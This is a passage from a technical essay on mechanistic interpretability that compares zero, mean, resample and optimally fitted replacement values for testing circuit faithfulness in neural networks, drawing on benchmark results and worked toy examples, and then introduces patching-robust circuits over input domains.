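Searching with zeros gave a larger circuit that did the task worse. But on induction, in a two-layer transformer with 305 edges, the circuits found with zeros generally had lower divergence. Conmy and colleagues could not say why, but they suggested that zeros may do more to disrupt components that work against the task. They also found lower divergence with zeros after shuffling the networks' weights so that they could no longer do induction. Low divergence under zero patching is therefore weak evidence that the search has found the real mechanism.

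The circuits can still share their main components. In one pair of induction runs at the same threshold, both searches kept the same two induction heads and the same head that attends to the previous word.

### Different searches, the same test

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, isolates the replacement value's effect on the search by testing every circuit with resample patching. The search uses edge attribution patching, which estimates from gradients how much patching each edge would change the output, and keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. *MIB* runs this search once with mean activations and once with activations from a counterfactual prompt, a version of the prompt with a different correct answer.

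Their score measures how far faithfulness is from perfect, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is best. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Random circuit | Search with means | Search with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1, IOI | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
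| Gemma-2, easy science questions | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1, hard science questions | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The counterfactual search did better in all eleven combinations of model and task for which the benchmark compares the two, by margins ranging from 0.02 to 0.26. The developers expected this advantage because the counterfactual search more closely resembles the test and isolates the difference between the two prompts.

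Another result suggests that the resemblance matters. The benchmark includes a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, so the edges each search finds can be checked against that circuit without patching. On this check, where higher is better, the search with means scored 0.78 and the counterfactual search scored 0.73. The gap is small and comes from a single model, but it gives no sign that the counterfactual search is better at finding the true circuit.

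These scores are more informative than a comparison of which edges two searches return. Chen and colleagues found two subgraphs for IOI that had almost no edges in common, and they used zeros for both. So if a search with zeros and a search with means return different edges, the replacement value may not be the cause. To tell, one would first have to know how much the result varies between runs with the same value.

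### Zeros and means compared directly

Several recent papers used zeros for their main experiments and repeated some of them with means, usually with similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing them with zeros or means hurt performance by similar amounts, and the difference was smaller than the variation between samples of problems.

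Li and Subramani (2026) made a broader comparison in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks. They removed each task's circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on that task and on the others. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the losses under zero patching and mean patching correlated at 0.97. For circuits of single neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they found the circuits. Their conclusions held with both replacement values.

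| Study | What they replaced | Measure | Zeros | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* | Five heads | Loss on GSM8K | 40.6% | 36.3% |
| Li and Subramani | Circuits of heads and MLP layers | Extra loss compared with random components | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Top 1% of units for grammar | Loss of accuracy | 7.6% | 7.9% |
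| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Random units | Loss of accuracy | 1.7% | 5.8% |

In the last two rows, mean patching did about as much damage as zero patching to the units that respond to grammar, but over three times as much to random units. The gap between the two groups, which is the evidence that the grammar units are special, was 5.9 percentage points with zero patching and 2.1 with mean patching.

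Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared zero and mean replacement separately for each model. The losses under the two had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five of the seven models, but 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2. Their mean was a single average over all units in all layers, and in the five models with high correlations it was within about 0.0001 of zero. Using that mean is almost the same as using zero, so the agreement in those models is little evidence about components with large means. GPT-2's averages often differed significantly from zero. Much of the evidence on circuits comes from GPT-2 small, so results from the other models are not a good reason to treat the choice as harmless there.

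Zero and mean patching can give conflicting results even for a single head. In an informal experiment, a hobbyist looked for the head that drives one sparse feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The feature responds to repeated words, and the prompts were 2,000 artificial sequences in which a word recurs. Zero patching lowered the feature's activation by 57% for head 3 and 12% for head 6. Mean patching raised it by 7% and 1% for the same heads, and had its largest effect on head 2, where the activation changed by 14%.

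The experiment covered one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run. The averages also came from the same prompts, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 sends the same signal whenever a word recurs, replacing its output with the mean preserves that signal, as with the idealised head in the previous section. Head 3 may therefore still matter, although the experiment does show that the ranking of heads can change with the replacement value.

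### Removing a circuit and removing everything else

Most of these comparisons removed a small part of the network. A faithfulness test removes everything else, which gives the replacement value much more influence. If later layers simply add up the patched activations, with weights $w_i$, the two outputs differ by

$$f_{\text{mean}} - f_{\text{zero}} = \sum_{i \in R} w_i \mu_i$$

where *R* is the set of replaced components and $\mu_i$ is the mean of component *i*. With five heads, the sum has five terms. When *R* is the complement of a sparse circuit, it includes most of the network. Some terms may cancel out, but there is no general reason to expect the total to be small.

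*Circuit Condensation* (2026) presents a way to train a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. Its circuits come from resample patching, and testing them with mean patching gave very different results across models. On the documentation task, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The extra training is probably not the main cause of this sensitivity, because circuits from the unmodified models were similarly sensitive when they left out a comparable share of edges. Circuits that held up under other replacement values generally kept most of the graph.

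Miller and colleagues had found that mean patching gave the higher score on a similar documentation task. Mean patching is therefore not always the easier test. A search that patches in activations from another prompt accepts each removal because the network still works with those activations, which doesn't ensure that it will also work with averages.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses mean patching to find attention heads in Llama models that matter for a task in several languages, then repeats its tests with zero patching. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing the selected heads reduced accuracy by 35%, while zeroing a comparison group with near-zero importance scores reduced it by 4%. The model kept 57% of its accuracy when only the selected heads remained and 44% when only the comparison group remained. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the comparison group did better than the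 selected heads in several languages. The paper attributes this to redundancy, or to the removal of other heads that interfere with the task. Under zero patching, heads that hardly matter can therefore look like a fairly faithful circuit.

### Does the replacement value define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not determine a best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. Their clearest evidence is the Tracr model that outputs the proportion of x's. This model uses the edge from the input to the second-layer attention head only for the position of each character. Resample patching preserves that information because positions are the same in every prompt of the same length. Zero patching destroys it, so the circuit needs the edge under zero patching but not under resample patching.

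Conmy and colleagues had used the circuit with this edge as their reference, but searched with activations from another input. Miller and colleagues defined the reference as the edges that the model needs under resample patching. They also adapted SP and a third method to patch edges, as ACDC already did. All three methods then recovered the circuits of both Tracr models perfectly, which removes the disagreement in this case. The first reference circuit includes the part that supplies each character's position, while the second starts with the positions already given.

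By the same reasoning, Miller and colleagues recommend zero patching for an IOI circuit that should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean patching for one that only has to choose the right name. The dataset used to compute the mean matters just as much. Unlike an average over IOI prompts, an average over ordinary text would not contain the information that a name should come next, so a circuit found with it would need to supply that information too.

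Some disagreements between patching methods remain even after researchers have stated their question. Mean patching and resample patching with the same control prompts preserve the same constants, so both suit the question of how the model chooses the right name, but they gave the IOI circuit different scores. Researchers could also specify whether they are testing if the circuit gives the right answer when the rest of the network is uninformative, or when it favours another answer. That distinction fully accounts for the 0% on the athletes task. It explains the difference in IOI scores less well, because the names in the control prompts are usually not among the two that the score compares.

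The goal is not to find a circuit specific to the average of seven particular prompts, so a score that changes when more control prompts are added contains estimation error and does not reflect a different task. Replacing activations with zeros or means can also cause damage by creating activations that the network never produces, and this damage is not informative about the task.

If every disagreement between replacement values is treated as a difference between tasks, no result can count against a circuit, because its discoverers can always reply that the value it failed with tests something else. Stating the question before the test reduces this danger, but researchers sometimes settle on a value after seeing results. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, uses zeros to find out what happens if a group of heads is "completely turned off". Zeros suit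 that question, but the paper reports that they were chosen partly because means had often barely distinguished between groups of heads in preliminary experiments.

Researchers can therefore use Miller and colleagues' conclusion to decide whether a circuit should include what stays constant across the prompts, provided they say which constants they want to take for granted. But the conclusion doesn't resolve the problem if a circuit's score changes between replacement values that suit the same question, because the score then depends on the particular activations researchers wrote in as well as on the circuit.

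## Do sampled or optimised replacement values avoid the choice?

Results still depend on the researcher's choices when replacement values are sampled or optimised. A value copied from a run on another input is always one that the network produces, but the researcher must choose that input. A constant fitted well by optimisation does less damage on average than any other constant, but the researcher must choose the dataset and the measure of damage.

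### Prompts that differ in one fact

Resample patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. If the two inputs differ in only one fact, the patch changes only what depends on that fact. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching with activations from "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question. Activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" change the language but keep the landmark.

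This precision also means that patching has no effect on a component that responds identically to both prompts, since its activation is the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses any that only indicate that the answer is a country.

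The choice of control prompt therefore affects what the circuit has to do. For IOI, Wang and colleagues replaced all three names, while *MIB* replaces only the last. In one *MIB* prompt, Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick then offers someone a nail. In the control prompt, Bob offers it. Activations from the control prompt still contain the names Nick and John, so the circuit may only need to supply which of them was repeated. If all three names change, it also has to supply the name John. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploratory patching, but to confirm a circuit they recommend prompts that vary everything it is supposed to compute.

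Some behaviours have no suitable matched prompt. Li and Janson compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later word by one position, so the patch puts the activation for "a" where the one for "city" should be. They think such mismatches explain why patching with a randomly chosen prompt does relatively little damage on greater-than, where all prompts share a template, and much more on IOI, where they don't.

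### What does it mean that a component doesn't matter?

*Causal scrubbing* argues for resample patching on the grounds that calling a component unimportant sensibly means that the network does not rely on how the component's activations relate to the particular prompt, though it may rely on their usual range and variation. Replacing the activation with one from a random input tests this directly, because it preserves the usual distribution and breaks the link to the prompt. The claim cannot be that the network ignores the activations entirely, because replacing them with enormous numbers would wreck almost any network.

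On this view, zero patching and mean patching test whether a slightly different network, without the component, would still work. The earlier examples, an average that the network never produces and a backup module that takes over, both result from testing this other network.

The decomposition $a(x) = \mu + d(x)$ shows what resample patching does instead. It keeps the mean μ and replaces the deviation $d(x)$ with the deviation on another input, $d(x')$. If a later component multiplies the activation by $w$ and the two inputs are independent, the average squared change is

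$$w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(d(x') - d(x))^2\big] = 2w^2\,\text{Var}(a)$$

This is twice the change under mean patching, and it exceeds the change under zero patching whenever the variance is greater than $\mu^2$. A value that the network produces can therefore cause a larger change than one it never produces.

The extra damage comes from information about the wrong input. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. On the first input, it gives the first label a probability of 1. Without the component's information, a sensible output would be a probability of 0.5 for each label, and the KL divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69. But if the researcher replaces the component's activation with the one from the second input, the classifier gives the second label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite.

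The sports circuit that scored 0% under resample patching had the same problem, because the patch supplied evidence for a particular wrong sport. Sampling more inputs does not solve the problem if the researcher averages the divergences, because one infinite value makes the average infinite. Averaging the classifier's output probabilities before computing the divergence would give 0.5 for each label if the two inputs are equally common, but this changes what the experiment measures.

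### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson propose to measure a component's importance by the best performance that the model could have achieved without it. Their method, optimal ablation, sets component *A* to the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[L\big(f_G(x \mid A = a),\, f_G(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_G(x \mid A = a)$ is the network's output with *A* fixed at *a*, and the loss *L* measures how far this is from the normal output. Their circuit experiments use the KL divergence as *L*. No formula gives $a^*$, so they start from the mean, which is the best constant in the earlier linear case, and improve it by gradient descent.

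If $g(a)$ is the expected loss when the component is fixed at *a*, zero patching gives $g(0)$ and mean patching gives $g(\mu)$. Neither can be lower than $g(a^*)$, because $a^*$ minimises *g*. Resample patching with an independently drawn input gives the average of $g(a)$ over the sampled values, which cannot be lower than $g(a^*)$ either. The comparison holds only for the same loss and the same prompts, and it assumes that gradient descent has found the minimum.

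The methods give different losses in the previous example, where a unit is 1 on a fifth of inputs and 0 on the rest. Suppose a later unit switches on when this activation exceeds 0.1, and the loss is the share of inputs on which the later unit is in the wrong state. Patching in the mean of 0.2 keeps the later unit always on, so the loss is 80%. Patching in zero keeps it always off, so the loss is 20%, the lowest any constant can give. Resample patching writes in a 1 a fifth of the time and a 0 otherwise, so its loss is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%.

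The proof doesn't cover activations from a matched prompt or Wang and colleagues' separate averages for each template, because both still depend on the original prompt and can reveal information about it.

Li and Janson patched each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small in turn and measured how much this hurt performance on IOI. The third column shows the ratio of the effect under optimal ablation to the effect under each other method, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts.

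| Replacement value | Mean KL divergence | Optimal effect as a share of this effect | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Activation on a random IOI prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over control prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Activation on a matched control prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
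| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than zero does, so Li and Janson attribute the entire difference between their effects to spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. By this reasoning, spoofing accounts for almost nine-tenths of the effect of zeroing a typical component.

Optimal ablation and matched prompts give nearly the same effect for the median component, but the mean effect is more than eight times as large with matched prompts. A minority of components must account for most of this gap. For those components, either the matched prompts inflate the effect by feeding the model misleading information, or the fitted constants understate it.

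For whole circuits, Li and Janson used a search method that learns the constants and the choice of edges together. At 1,000 edges, their IOI circuits had a KL divergence 32% lower with optimal constants than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means, and 88% lower than with random prompts. They ran a separate search for each type of replacement value, so these figures reflect its effect on both the search and the test.

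They also used a single constant per component for all positions, which makes the method easier to apply to ordinary text, where positions don't line up. But greedy removal, as in ACDC, is impractical with optimal constants. The best constant for one component depends on which others are patched, so the search would have to refit the constants for every removal it considers.

### Can a fitted constant hide a component's importance?

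A fitted constant can hide anything that a component does identically on every prompt in the dataset. For example, the idealised head that detects a repeated name has the same output on every IOI prompt, so optimal ablation gives it an importance of zero. Researchers can avoid this with mean patching by averaging over control prompts, but not with optimal ablation as defined, because it requires fitting the constants on the task's own prompts.

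Optimal ablation can also hide the importance of a component that has a backup. In the dropout example from *Causal scrubbing*, zeroing module M2 does little damage because M3 takes over. Optimal ablation can't do more damage than zeroing, so it also fails to show that the network normally relies on M2. In general, if some constant makes a component look unimportant, optimal ablation will too.

Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate dormant mechanisms. They consider this unlikely on sufficiently complex tasks, because keeping many such mechanisms would waste a network's capacity. This argument is weak for IOI, because GPT-2 small has backup name movers and Chen and colleagues found two working subgraphs with almost no edges in common.

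Fitting the constants might also give the network an ability to do the task that the circuit itself lacks. Li and Janson tested this by fitting constants for random circuits. On IOI, the random circuits had an average KL divergence of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for the circuit found by search. On greater-than, the figures were 0.90 and 0.03. Fitted constants therefore cannot produce the behaviour from arbitrary components. But a random circuit probably breaks the backup mechanism as well as the main one, so the test doesn't show whether the constants cause a backup to take over in a circuit found by search.

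Li and Janson's other evidence comes from circuits found by hand. When measured with optimal constants, the best IOI circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than the manual one. With the other replacement values, circuits smaller than the manual one had divergences 84–85% lower. They infer that the other values exaggerate the manual circuit's faults, since its discoverers studied the mechanism carefully and presumably included the important parts. The fitted constants may instead make up for parts that the manual circuit lacks. Deciding between these explanations would require independent evidence that the manual circuit is complete.

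Optimal ablation is a good measure of whether the model could work without information from a component. It is a less reliable measure of whether the model normally uses that component, which is usually what a circuit is meant to show.

### A comparison under one test

*MIB* provides some evidence on how well the different values work in a search. Its faithfulness score $f(C_k)$ is the share of the logit difference that a circuit with a fraction *k* of the model's edges recovers, after subtracting the score of the empty circuit. The benchmark combines the scores for different sizes in two ways:

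$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. *MIB* approximates both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

The CMD scores from *MIB* in the previous section came from searches with means and with counterfactual prompts. *MIB* also reports results for the same search with optimal constants on the two smaller models. The last row gives the score for recovering the edges of a known circuit, where 1 is best.

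| Model and task | Means | Optimal constants | Counterfactual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Model with a known IOI circuit | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Optimal constants did about as well as means except on the multiple-choice task, where they did much better. Counterfactual prompts had the best CMD scores, as expected from their resemblance to the test, but did slightly worse than the other replacements on the known circuit.

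This is only a partial test of Li and Janson's method, because in the benchmark the constants were fitted before the search, rather than together with the circuit, to save computation. CMD also gives little information about very sparse circuits, because circuits with under 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the range it averages over.

The search method can matter more than the replacement value. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, the three replacement values gave CMD scores between 0.15 and 0.18. With counterfactual prompts, estimating each edge's effect from several gradients instead of one improved the score from 0.15 to 0.02. The same change made no difference for GPT-2 small.

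Later entries to the benchmark also improved the search. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries did particularly well at finding circuits when they combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution to the behaviour is unstable.

### Realistic values in unrealistic combinations

A network's activations depend on each other, so values that each occur naturally may never occur together. Li and Janson point out that one can usually predict a neuron's activation almost exactly from the others in its layer. Changing almost any activation by itself therefore creates a combination that the network would never produce.

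Suppose a circuit contains a unit with activation $u = x$, and its complement contains a unit with activation $v = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. A later unit in the circuit computes $\text{ReLU}(v - u)$. Without patching, this later unit is always off, because $x^2$ is never larger than $x$ in this range. If the original input has $x = 0.2$ and we replace $v$ with its value from an input where $x = 0.8$, then $u$ is 0.2, $v$ is 0.64, and the later unit outputs 0.44. Patching $v$ in this way turns the later unit on for a third of all pairs of inputs. Mean patching sets $v$ to 1/3 and also turns the later unit on for a third of inputs, while zero patching always leaves it off.

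A faithfulness test with resample patching always mixes at least two inputs, because the circuit runs on the original prompt while the complement's activations come from another. Replacement values from a single control prompt are at least consistent with each other, but values from different prompts can also conflict with one another.

*Causal scrubbing* gives an example with four unimportant activations, two feeding into each of two later components. A researcher could draw their replacement values from one input, two or four, and the paper describes all three options as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. Drawing more of the values separately tests a stronger claim, that the correlations between those activations don't matter either. By default, the method uses the same random input for all the unimportant activations that feed into a given component.

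The number of inputs can grow quickly. *Causal scrubbing* tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, and a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs. Two less specific versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance, while the full version recovered 72%. The paper treats the drop as a sign that the explanation was subtly wrong. Some of the drop may instead come from conflicts between inputs, and the score doesn't separate these causes. A co-author later wrote that they were no longer sure how to interpret such scores.

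Breaking correlations can also make a network look better than it is. Suppose two components each add an error of +1 or −1 to the output, and the two errors always have the same sign. The square of the total error is then always 4. If the researcher draws the two errors from different inputs, they cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. *Causal scrubbing* lists this among the ways that an incomplete explanation can pass its test.

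In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often move activations away from their natural distribution. They distinguish harmless shifts, which don't affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways and can change the network's behaviour. The unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(v - u)$ is a simple hidden pathway. If the later layers read only *u*, the same mismatch between *u* and *v* would be harmless.

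Grant and colleagues adapted a training loss to keep the activations produced by an intervention closer to natural ones. They report that this makes pernicious shifts less likely and preserves what the interventions can reveal. But an activation can be close to the natural distribution even if no input produces it.

Realism is not a sufficient test either. Li and Janson note that a patch can mislead the network into treating the input as a different one, even if the resulting combination is entirely natural.

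### A finite set of tests

All these methods test a circuit with a limited number of replacement values. Zero patching, mean patching and optimal ablation normally use one set of values for the whole complement. Resample patching uses one set for each pair of prompts, so *MIB*'s public IOI test, with 1,000 prompts and a fixed counterfactual for each, tries at most 1,000 sets. Researchers usually average the results, which can hide individual failures.

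*Causal scrubbing* notes that its method can only construct tests from the available data. More prompts would cover more cases, but a circuit that passes may still fail with activations from a prompt outside the dataset, or from an input slightly different from one in it. Ruling out such failures over a continuous range of inputs requires a proof, because a finite sample cannot cover them all.

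## What does it mean for a circuit to be robust over a patching domain?

A circuit is robust over a patching domain if its output stays within the tolerance whenever the rest of the network takes its activations from an input in that domain. The domain is a continuous region, such as all images that differ slightly from a given one. Hadad and colleagues introduced this requirement and call a circuit that meets it patching-robust.

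### The definition

Let *x* be the reference input, on which the circuit has to reproduce the network's output. The patching domain $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of inputs whose activations may serve as replacement values. In their experiments, Hadad and colleagues use a neighbourhood of *x*:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{z : |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every coordinate } i\}$$

The radius ε is the largest change to any one coordinate. For an image, every pixel can change by up to ε at the same time.

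Each input *z* in the domain gives the components outside the circuit some set of activations. The reachable activations, written $\mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z})$, are all the sets that arise in this way. The circuit *C* is patching-robust at *x* if

$$\forall \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z}): \quad \| f_C(x \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x) \| \le \delta$$

The patched output on *x* must be within δ of the normal output on *x*, no matter which reachable activations the complement takes. With several reference inputs, this must hold for each one. For image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues measure the difference in the logit of the correct class.

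For any single *z*, this is resample patching from *z* into a run on *x*. The result is always compared with the network's output on *x*, even if its output on *z* is different. The definition also requires that the difference not exceed δ for any *z* in the domain, so one bad input is enough for a circuit to fail, however well it does on average.

Explanations in terms of input features involve a similar distinction. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) look for a small set of features, such as pixels, that is enough to determine a classifier's prediction. They describe three ways to treat the other features: set them to a fixed baseline, sample them from a distribution, or let them take every value within some distance of the original. The first corresponds to zero or mean patching, the second to resample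 patching, and the third to patching robustness. They note that results from the first depend heavily on which baseline is chosen, and they consider the third most useful in safety-critical systems, where a single counterexample may matter.

### The three-unit network over a range

The three-unit network from the earlier sections outputs $2h_1 + h_2 + h_3$, which is 5.4 on the reference input (1, 0.4). The tolerance is 0.5. Over a domain of radius ε, $h_1$ ranges from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and $h_3$ ranges from 0.4 − ε to 0.4 + ε but never falls below zero. The unit $h_2$ is 3 on every input.

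Greedy removal returned $\{h_1, h_2\}$ with zeros and $\{h_1\}$ with means. In both cases, $h_3$ is the only unit outside the circuit that varies, and it can move the output by at most ε. Both circuits are therefore patching-robust up to a radius of 0.5. At 0.6, $h_3$ can reach 1.0, which raises the output to 6.0, and both circuits fail.

Greedy removal can also use the range test directly. For each removal, the table shows the largest change in output that it and the removals already accepted in the same row allow together.

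| Radius | Remove $h_3$? | Remove $h_2$? | Remove $h_1$? | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6: keep | 0: remove | 1.2: keep | $\{h_1, h_3\}$ |
| 0.2 | 0.2: remove | 0.2: remove | 0.6: keep | $\{h_1\}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.1: remove | 0.1: remove | 0.3: remove | Empty |

The result depends on the radius because a wider domain lets each unit vary more. At a radius of 0.6, the search keeps $h_3$, which it removed under both zero and mean patching, but at 0.1 it removes everything. Like mean patching, the range test never keeps $h_2$, because a constant unit has only one reachable activation.

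This network is invented, so its numbers only illustrate the definition. But the certified circuits that Hadad and colleagues found for handwritten digits also grew with the radius, from an average of about 11 neurons at 0.005 to about 23 at 0.05.

### All the replacement values come from one input

The reachable activations are joint values: the whole complement takes its activations from the same *z*. This can change the verdict on a circuit. Suppose $h_3$ depends on the first input coordinate instead of the second:

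$$h_3 = \text{ReLU}(1.4 - x_1)$$

On the reference input it is still 0.4. At a radius of 0.2, raising $x_1$ to 1.2 adds 0.4 to the output through $h_1$ and subtracts 0.2 through $h_3$. The output rises by only 0.2, so the empty circuit passes. If each unit varied separately over its own range, $h_1$ could be 1.2 while $h_3$ was 0.6. The output would then rise by 0.6, and the empty circuit would fail because of a combination that no input produces.

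Joint values don't remove the mismatch between the circuit, which computes from *x*, and its complement, which takes its activations from *z*. The mismatch is small in a small domain, where *x* and *z* are close, but it grows with the radius. Some of Hadad and colleagues' results on minimal circuits also assume what they call closure under concatenation, which means that any two partial sets of reachable activations can be combined into another reachable set. The original three-unit network satisfies this assumption because $h_1$ and $h_3$ depend on different coordinates, but the variant does not.

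The right domain is less clear for text, because replacing a word is not a small change to a number. Ladner and Althoff (2026) face this problem in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, which studies sparse autoencoders and similar networks that stand in for parts of a language model. Their related definition requires the stand-in to be within δ of the original at every point of a continuous set of activations. The domain they propose contains the vectors that represent each word's synonyms and all the points between them, although most of those points represent no word.

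Current verifiers cannot propagate this set through a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff therefore build a separate set at each layer, containing the activations on altered sentences and everything between them. Such a set can include activations that the model never produces and miss some that it does, so a guarantee over it may not hold for every reachable activation.

### Moving the input instead of the replacement value

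Hadad and colleagues also define input robustness, where the replacement values α stay fixed and the input varies. A circuit is input-robust if

$$\forall z \in \mathcal{Z}: \quad \| f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta$$

Here the circuit and the full network both receive *z*, and the complement keeps the same zeros or means throughout. This tests whether a circuit faithful on one input remains faithful on nearby inputs, but the researcher still has to choose α.

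The three-unit network shows that neither kind of robustness implies the other. The table gives the largest radius at which each circuit passes.

| Circuit | Fixed values for the input test | Patching-robust up to | Input-robust up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{h_1, h_2\}$ | Zero | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| $\{h_1\}$ | Means | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With $h_3$ set to zero, the first circuit's error on *z* equals $h_3$'s contribution. This error is 0.4 on the reference input and can exceed the tolerance of 0.5 once the radius is above 0.1. At a radius of 0.2, the first circuit is therefore not input-robust, although it is patching-robust. With $h_3$ set to its mean of 0.5, the second circuit's error is the distance between $h_3$ and 0.5. Since $h_3$ is never negative, this error exceeds 0.5 only when $h_3$ is above 1.0, which requires a radius above 0.6. The second circuit is therefore still input-robust at a radius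 of 0.6, but it is not patching-robust at that radius.

A circuit can also be required to pass both tests at once, for every input in one domain and every set of replacement values reachable from another:

$$\forall z \in \mathcal{Z},\; \forall \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z}'): \quad \| f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta$$

This is stricter. In the three-unit example, if both domains have radius ε, the normal value of $h_3$ can be as low as 0.4 − ε while its replacement is as high as 0.4 + ε. The error can reach 2ε, so both circuits pass only up to a radius of 0.25.

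### When the radius is too small

At a radius of zero, the domain contains only *x*, so the complement receives the activations it would have had anyway, and the patched run is identical to the normal run. Every circuit passes, including the empty one. Activations in the usual kinds of network change continuously with the input, so for any positive tolerance there is also some radius above zero at which every circuit passes.

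The empty circuit shows when this happens. If every component takes its activation from *z*, the patched output is simply the network's output on *z*. The empty circuit is therefore patching-robust exactly when

$$\forall z \in \mathcal{Z}: \quad \| f_G(z) - f_G(x) \| \le \delta$$

The empty circuit passes if the network's own output changes by no more than the tolerance over the whole domain. In the three-unit network, the output changes by up to 3ε, so the empty circuit passes up to a radius of about 0.17. Below that radius, passing doesn't distinguish a larger circuit from the empty one. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking that the empty circuit fails before they interpret any other result.

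Input robustness doesn't have this problem, because at a radius of zero it reduces to the ordinary test with a fixed replacement value, which a circuit can fail.

In an experiment on handwritten digits that required both kinds of robustness, Hadad and colleagues found that the search removed every component in one case, which they excluded from their results. They used a radius of 0.01 for the input and 0.012 for the replacement values, with a tolerance of 2.0. They warn that too small a radius gives trivial circuits, while too large a radius includes unrealistic inputs. They chose their radii from the ranges common in earlier verification work, or by trying values until circuit size and robustness were reasonably balanced. Anyone using the range test therefore has to choose a domain instead of a replacement value.

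### Zero and the mean may lie outside the domain

Even a circuit that survives infinitely many replacement values survives zeros and means only if those values are reachable from the domain. The next table shows how the three circuits from the greedy searches perform under zero and mean patching.

| Circuit | Radius of the search | Largest error over the domain | Error with means | Error with zeros |
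|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{h_1, h_3\}$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| $\{h_1\}$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Empty | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 5.4 |

All three circuits fail under zero patching. The first two fail mainly because $h_2$ is 3 on every input, so it cannot reach zero at any radius. The empty circuit also fails under mean patching. Over its domain, $h_1$ stays between 0.9 and 1.1, while the mean of $h_1$ over the dataset is 0.2.

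The components in the complement may not all be able to reach their zero or mean values at once, even if each can do so separately. This is true even when the means are taken over the domain itself.

Zero and mean patching also remove information that a small domain preserves. Suppose the reference input is an image of a handwritten 7. If the radius is small, every image in the domain still looks like a 7, so the activations patched into the complement still contain evidence for a 7. A circuit can therefore pass the range test even when much of the recognition depends on its complement. Mean patching over all ten digits would remove most of that evidence.

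A small domain therefore tests whether changes in the complement can disturb the output near *x*, but it is a poor test of whether the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself. To claim that it can, a researcher would need a domain that includes inputs with different answers. This is a much stricter requirement, because the circuit then has to outweigh the most misleading activations that any of those inputs can produce.

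### How a fixed value can miss a failure

The opposite mistake is also possible: a circuit can pass with zeros and fail over a very small domain. Suppose four units outside a circuit feed directly into the output, with weights of +8, −8, +8 and −8. Each unit reads its own input coordinate, and each has an activation of 0.05 on the reference input. Together they contribute

$$8(0.05) - 8(0.05) + 8(0.05) - 8(0.05) = 0$$

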